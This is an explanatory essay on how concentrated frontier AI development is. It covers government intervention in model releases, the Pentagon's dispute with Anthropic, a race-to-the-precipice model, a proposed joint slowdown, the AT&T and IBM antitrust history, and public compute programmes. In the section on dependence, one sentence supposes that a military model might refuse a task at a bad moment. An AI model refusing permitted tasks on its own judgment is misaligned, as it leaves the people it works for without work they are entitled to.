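A government can intervene in the release of AI models without an invitation from their developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to the best models up to 30 days before their release, and stated that the government did not intend to require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

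The government thus kept a leading developer's best products off the market for 19 days without a new law. Over such a short period, Anthropic depended on the government's consent more than the government depended on Anthropic's models. Customers who relied on those models had to switch or wait. Concentration made the order more effective, because officials had to deal with only one company. They could not have withdrawn an open-weight model this way, since people would already have had copies. The interruption does not seem to have hurt Anthropic for long, as its revenue rose 47 percent in the next quarter.

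Anthropic's other dispute was with the Pentagon, a customer. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's claim that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full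 court for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both sides worried about dependence. An army that relies on a model has reason to fear that the developer might change it, or that the model might refuse a task at a bad moment. A developer may lose control over how an army uses its model once the contract is signed. Each side could say no because it had alternatives. The Pentagon could buy comparable models from Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic had enough other customers and investors to raise about $91.6 billion from the public less than two months after losing the appeal. An AI laboratory that rejected ARPA's terms in the 1960s would have found it much harder to carry on.

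If there had been only one frontier developer, either the Pentagon would have had to accept a private company's limits or the government would have had to force the company to comply. Having more developers lets the government turn to another one, but it also makes it harder for any developer to enforce ethical limits, because a competitor may accept the contract without those limits.

### The case for few developers

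The METR and Redwood test took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks of skilled work. Repeating it at five developers would take 30 person-weeks, and at fifty, 300. Few people have the skills to do it, so outsiders could inspect a small group of developers much more thoroughly than a large one. Large developers can also better afford the specialists and secure buildings that protect models from theft.

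Extra developers add risk even if each is equally careful. Suppose each one has a 2 percent chance a year of having a dangerous model stolen. With four developers, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 8 percent a year. With sixteen, it is about 28 percent. An outage does less harm at a small developer than at a large one, but a stolen model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whatever its developer's market share.

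This argument applies only to models that are dangerous, and it is weaker if a similar model soon becomes free to download. Open-weight models trail the leading models by about three months on general tests and six to seven months on cyber capabilities, so even perfect security at the leading developers would give the public only months of extra safety.

Governments could also get some of the benefits of concentration without limiting the number of developers. Five companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could track the largest training runs of many developers by monitoring those companies' data centres.

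### When does an extra competitor make a race more dangerous?

The public might also be safer with few developers because each has less reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

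A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 5, the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is five times what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

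Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution.

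More teams therefore mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. The other cases have different formulas. The table shows the probability of disaster they give when *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
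| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When risk-taking matters a lot, with μ at 1, going from two teams to five makes a disaster more likely, whatever the teams know about capability. The extra teams reduce the danger only when capability matters much more and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, and a close race is more likely with five teams than with two.

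Frontier AI in 2026 falls somewhere between the last two rows. Every developer can see roughly where it stands from public leaderboards, and in the model, extra competitors always increase the danger when everyone's capability is public. But developers also keep stronger systems private, so nobody knows the exact order.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but they find that lower enmity always helps too. With μ at 5 and every team's capability public, merging five teams into two cuts the probability of disaster from 22 to 10 percent. Keeping all five teams but halving their enmity cuts it to 12 percent. Developers could reduce enmity by sharing safety research or some of the benefits of success, without reducing customers' choice.

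The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. It has only one winner, whereas real developers release similar AI systems within weeks of each other. Safety in the model only slows teams down, but real customers may pay more for a reliable product. Every team in the model also has the same chance of being strong, but a real newcomer two years behind probably has no effect on how fast the leaders move. The number of developers close to the frontier is therefore a better guide to the pressure to cut corners than the total number.

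### The proposed joint slowdown

In September 2026 a public debate began about whether the largest developers should slow down together. The companies called for an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell.

The argument for an antitrust exemption is that developers may need to slow down together. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival, so slowing down might not make anyone safer. If all the leaders slow down together, none of them loses its place. But an agreement to delay better models looks a lot like an illegal agreement to restrict output, so companies that made one could be sued. Armstrong and colleagues also considered such agreements and thought them most useful when a race is particularly dangerous.

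Critics think the companies would benefit too much. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported their concern that a slowdown could consolidate the frontier laboratories' power just as many others were trying to catch up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but suggested a way to organise safety talks until political leaders in Washington take charge.

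A slowdown would protect the leading developers only if their competitors had to slow down too. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone stopped improving their models for six months, a developer three months behind could catch up about halfway through, and the leaders would lose their advantage. If the pause applied to everyone, the same developer would still be three months behind at the end. The leaders would keep selling the best models and save the money they normally spend training better ones. A successful cartel gets much the same benefits, so the critics have a point even if the developers' fears are sincere.

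An American pause would also not bind Chinese developers or their government. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a six-month pause could use up most of the American lead, though American chip controls might slow Chinese developers down.

Agreements are easier to keep in small groups. If each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 81 percent with four developers and 44 percent with sixteen. But a small group can also agree more easily on prices. A narrow exemption, limited to safety measures and with officials present at the talks, would answer part of the critics' objection, but it would not help a smaller developer that had to stop while it was behind.

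### How the dangers change as developers multiply

Some dangers fall as the number of developers grows and others rise, though most have an important exception.

| Danger | With more developers | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Customers lose every AI service at once | Falls | Rivals that share a data centre can still fail together |
| Every model makes the same mistake | Falls somewhat | The most accurate models make similar errors |
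| A company uses its models to seize power | Falls | A head of state may need only one willing supplier |
| A government cannot replace a supplier | Falls | Developers find it harder to insist on ethical limits |
| Outsiders cannot inspect developers properly | Could go either way | Refusal is harder to defend, but evaluators have more companies to cover |
| Thieves obtain a dangerous model | Rises | The difference is small if open models soon catch up |
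| Developers cut corners to win a race | Usually rises | It can fall if skill matters most and teams know only their own |
| Developers cannot agree to slow down | Rises | A small group can also agree on prices |

These dangers change at different rates as the number of developers grows. If each AI service is down 1 percent of the time, for unrelated reasons, a customer with one supplier has no service for about 88 hours a year. With two suppliers, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year, and with three, all are down for about half a minute. Adding a second supplier therefore removes 99 percent of the downtime, while adding a fourth saves only about half a minute a year. The risk of theft rises much more steadily, by almost 2 percentage points for each of the first few developers in the earlier example.

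For the most dangerous models, a handful of developers is probably safer than one or several dozen, provided that outsiders can inspect them. But the benefit of a second or third developer depends on how independent it is of the first. Today's frontier developers often rent computing power from the same cloud companies, and TSMC makes nearly all of their chips.

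## What has reduced such dependence before, and what is being tried now?

American telephone companies once relied on one equipment maker almost as heavily as AI developers now rely on TSMC. AT&T owned most of the country's telephone companies and Western Electric, which made their equipment and had more than 90 percent of the market. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and to split Western Electric into three competing firms.

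The government settled for much less, partly because it depended on AT&T. The company's research arm, Bell Laboratories, had developed radar for the Allies in the Second World War and operated Sandia, a centre for developing nuclear weapons. The Defense Department lobbied against breaking up AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System.

### The decree that opened Bell's patents

In January 1956 AT&T accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. It had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to nearly anyone who asked. It had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. The decree also barred AT&T from every industry except telecommunications, but let it keep Western Electric.

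Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether free access led other companies to invent more. They counted patent citations, because an inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite the patent even if its owner charges nothing. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that had other owners but came from the same year and field and had received the same number of citations before 1949.

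Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups of patents at about the same rate. In 1955, after AT&T had offered to license Bell's patents, they began citing Bell's patents more often than the others. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

Over the first five years, the decree increased citations by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later said the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

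Citations are a rough measure, because patent examiners add some of them and a citation doesn't show what an invention is worth. But the two groups had moved together for six years, so Bell having better patents would not easily explain the sudden change.

The decree had no such effect in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other makers' telephones. A newcomer could use Bell's technology for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

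Open-weight models work similarly today. They give other companies a developer's current technology but no right to the next version. A start-up can build a medical product on a free model, but it will find it much harder to sell an email assistant to people who already use Google's or Microsoft's.

### Did breaking up AT&T cost too much research?

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to the company's breakup. From January 1984, seven independent companies ran the local telephone networks. They had to give every long-distance company equal access and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

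*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) tested the common objection that a dominant company will stop paying for long-term research if it is broken up. It compared fields in which Bell had been active with similar fields in which it had not. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patents fell by 24 percent, or about 107 a year, but the number of important ones did not fall. Other companies more than made up for the decline, and the overall increase was about 1,065 patents a year. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies.

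These results address only part of the objection, because much basic science never leads to a patent. Radio astronomy, for example, began at Bell Laboratories. The National Research Council reported that the laboratory kept funding long-term research after the breakup but tied it more closely to the company's needs. Microsoft, by contrast, began to fund more long-term research as its dominance of the software industry grew. The breakup therefore probably reduced some basic research that patent counts don't measure.

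The telephone equipment industry was also fairly cheap to enter. The number of American companies in it rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. A new frontier developer might need billions of dollars a year for compute alone. If a court separated Google DeepMind from Google's advertising business, DeepMind could lose its main source of money without many new laboratories appearing to make up for it. Separating a cloud business from a model developer would be closer to the AT&T case, because it would stop the cloud company from favouring its own models over a customer's.

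### IBM starts charging for software

In the 1960s IBM included software and services in the price of its computers. A customer who had already paid for IBM's programs had little reason to buy similar ones from an independent company. IBM announced in June 1969 that it would charge separately for software and services, and began doing so in January 1970, according to Employbl's *January 1, 1970*. Burton Grad, who worked on the change at IBM, writes in *A personal recollection* (2002) that many people consider it a pivotal event in the growth of the software market.

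The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. Reason's *IBM* (1974) counted a dozen antitrust suits against the company since 1968. The software firm Applied Data Research sued in April 1969. Its founder Martin Goetz said in an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013) that it wanted to protect the products it planned to sell.

People still disagree about how much the government's suit mattered. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., announced a task force on separate pricing in December 1968, a month before the government sued, so the suit cannot have started the change, though the threat of one could have. In another discussion from the Computer History Museum (2013), Williams, a former IBM employee, agreed that the original motive was to ward off antitrust suits, and Grad thought this was publicly known at the time. Watts Humphrey,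 an IBM programming manager, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10* that people were "very concerned" about the Justice Department while a company committee studied software prices.

Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) argues that IBM would probably have introduced separate pricing anyway, because computer companies have combined and separated their products throughout the industry's history. That history is a good reason to expect separate pricing sooner or later, but it doesn't explain why IBM chose 1969. The insiders' accounts do explain the timing, although they were given decades later. Legal pressure probably brought the change forward by an unknown number of years.

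The government dropped its case against IBM in 1982 without winning anything. If the suit helped independent software companies, it did so by worrying IBM's managers at the start.

### Spreading research money across agencies

Antitrust cases gave outsiders access to technology and customers, but researchers also needed funding. The American government provided it through several agencies. The National Research Council counts this variety of funders among the main reasons federal computing research succeeded.

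DARPA's large contracts for a few teams complemented NSF's smaller, peer-reviewed grants to individual researchers at many universities. NASA, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health concentrated their funding on their own fields. NASA, for instance, supported DENDRAL, an early expert system that worked out the structure of molecules.

Projects could also move between agencies as they grew. DARPA paid for the ARPANET, an experimental computer network, and in 1975 handed its management to another defence agency. NSF built networks for universities in the 1980s. One of these, NSFNET, absorbed the ARPANET in 1989 and became the backbone of the internet.

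The agencies' different methods brought more kinds of researcher into the field, but also made it harder to replace one agency's funding with another's. If a laboratory lost a DARPA contract worth $3 million a year and a typical NSF grant were worth $150,000 a year, it would need 20 grants to replace the money. A new agency makes funding less concentrated, but it makes an existing laboratory less dependent only if it would pay for the same work. That is why a second funder could rescue a modest database project in the 1970s, while no civilian agency replaced DARPA's university money after 2001.

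### Public computing in the United States

Researchers today often need computing time as much as they need grants. NSF launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give them free access to computers, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

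The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is now making the resource permanent. It has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre. That money pays for coordination, training and a website, while agencies and companies supply most of the computing. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supplies university researchers with cloud computing and models. This makes them less dependent on a company job or a large grant, but NAIRR itself depends on companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 25 private partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. If a partner stopped donating, NSF would have to find the money or cut the service.

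The Genesis Mission is much larger, with a total federal commitment of more than $5 billion (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). President Trump created it in November 2025 to apply AI to science. He did so by executive order, so a later president could end it the same way. The Energy Department is building a shared platform of computers, data and models, and had selected 278 projects by July 2026. More than 15 agencies now take part.

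The Energy Department made its first Genesis Mission awards, worth more than $320 million, in December 2025. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget, and that some of it went to work the department was already supporting.

Genesis adds public money to a field that companies dominate, which should make research funding slightly less concentrated. But the White House leads the programme, and the agencies work on a shared list of challenges, including new drugs, a more reliable power grid and weapons components. If agencies move their existing budgets towards that list, researchers with other ideas will have fewer independent places to apply. Genesis is also meant to use AI in science, so it will probably have little effect on who builds frontier models.

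### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union wants more computing capacity of its own for training advanced models. On 30 July 2026 it invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU and its member states hope to provide more than €10 billion and, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, expect to attract another €20 billion in private money.

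Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed at that point. EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs Europe's joint supercomputing programme, described the gigafactories as still to come in its notice for a November event, *User Forum Webinar* (2026).

If companies build the gigafactories, European developers will be able to rent computing power without going to an American cloud company. However, Stan points out that the chips will still be American, so the United States could limit future deliveries with an export rule.

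### How public programmes compare with one developer

OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. The table shows how long each programme's money would last at that rate, counting a euro as $1.20.

| Programme | Total money | Time it would cover |
|---|---:|---:|
| NAIRR operations centre, over five years | $35 million | 6 hours |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 18 hours |
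| European gigafactories, committed by July 2026 | about €1 billion | 9 days |
| NAIRR as proposed in 2023, over six years | $2.6 billion | 19 days |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | over $5 billion | 37 days |
| European gigafactories, including hoped-for private money | €30 billion | 263 days |

The comparison overstates the relative size of the public programmes, because it covers several years of their funding but only one year of OpenAI's. Much of the Genesis money pays for research and data, which OpenAI's compute figure excludes. Brookings called even the original $2.6 billion plan for NAIRR modest compared with industry's spending.

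A programme this small cannot pay for a public competitor to OpenAI, but it can still be useful. A university group that wants to study how an open-weight model works may need a few dozen chips for a month, and a free allocation could decide whether the project happens.

A more serious objection is that public programmes buy from the companies they are supposed to balance. The Department of Energy (2026) secured more than $800 million of support for Genesis from partners, including computing credits, cloud services and access to models. A Department of Energy (2026) presentation lists two new machines built with Nvidia and Oracle, and one with AMD. Using AMD too gives the department some protection against a dispute with Nvidia, but both companies rely on TSMC to make their leading chips.

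Gahntz suggests that governments attach conditions to public AI spending and use their own purchases to support alternative suppliers. For example, a government could require software written for a public data centre to run on two companies' chips. The software would cost more to develop at first, but the centre could then change suppliers without making its users rewrite it.

### Antitrust inquiries

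Competition authorities are also looking at companies that control several parts of the supply chain. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes two American inquiries. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and now competes with them in data-centre chips. The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's agreement to buy the model-sharing website Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Unlike the FTC's 2025 staff report on cloud partnerships, these inquiries could lead directly to a court case.

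Hugging Face matters because developers who use other companies' chips also find their models there. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to all of them. The worry is that Nvidia could gradually make models easier to run on its own chips and CUDA software than on anyone else's. Ten civil society groups have warned European authorities that Europe might swap its dependence on foreign models for dependence on Nvidia's chips.

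EU officials are examining Nvidia's promise, but they may not have the power to review the purchase. The EU can normally review a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai, which also fell below the threshold. A European court was due to rule on that case in December 2026, and a victory for Nvidia would make it harder for the EU to review small but important purchases.

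In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it. The regulator had already reached similar decisions on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Merger law is poorly suited to such deals, since a developer can depend on a supplier for most of its compute while its founders keep control of the company.

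A successful case against Nvidia or Arm would affect the chip layer, and the Hugging Face case would also affect how models are shared. But blocking a merger mostly stops concentration from rising. Nvidia's share of the chip market would not change if it were blocked from buying Hugging Face.

### Making it easier to leave a cloud company

Rules on switching address dependence more directly, because they try to make a supplier replaceable rather than reduce its market share. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with at most two months' notice. It also requires providers to help with the move, and from January 2027 it is due to ban switching charges.

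Suppose a company stores a million gigabytes with a cloud provider that charges 5 cents a gigabyte to take data out. The ban on such charges would save it $50,000 if it switched providers. That would help a small firm, but the firm may spend several times as much rewriting software it built around the old provider's services.

Switching rules do even less for a frontier developer. Moving data for free would not cancel the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three cloud companies. Software written for Amazon's Trainium chips also has to be changed before it can run on Nvidia's. Switching rules therefore mainly help businesses that buy AI services, and Gahntz counts these rules among the few policies that would help in almost any future market.

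A British official inquiry found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the cloud market, enough on their own to put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration at 1,800 or more. The inquiry recommended that the competition authority consider using its newer powers over large digital companies, which would let it set rules for the two firms without first proving they had broken the law.

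### Public money for open models

Governments can also pay for models that anyone may use. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. They published the training data and methods as well, so researchers can study how the model was made, which they can't do with most commercial open-weight models.

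A public open model reduces dependence at the model layer, because its users can keep running it after the funding ends. Such models have done little so far to reduce concentration at the frontier, where companies such as Moonshot build the strongest open-weight models. Those companies can stop releasing weights at any time, so a public alternative could be valuable even if it were a year or two behind.

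The largest American effort of this kind is a $152 million project at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for scientists. It was announced in August 2025, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia.
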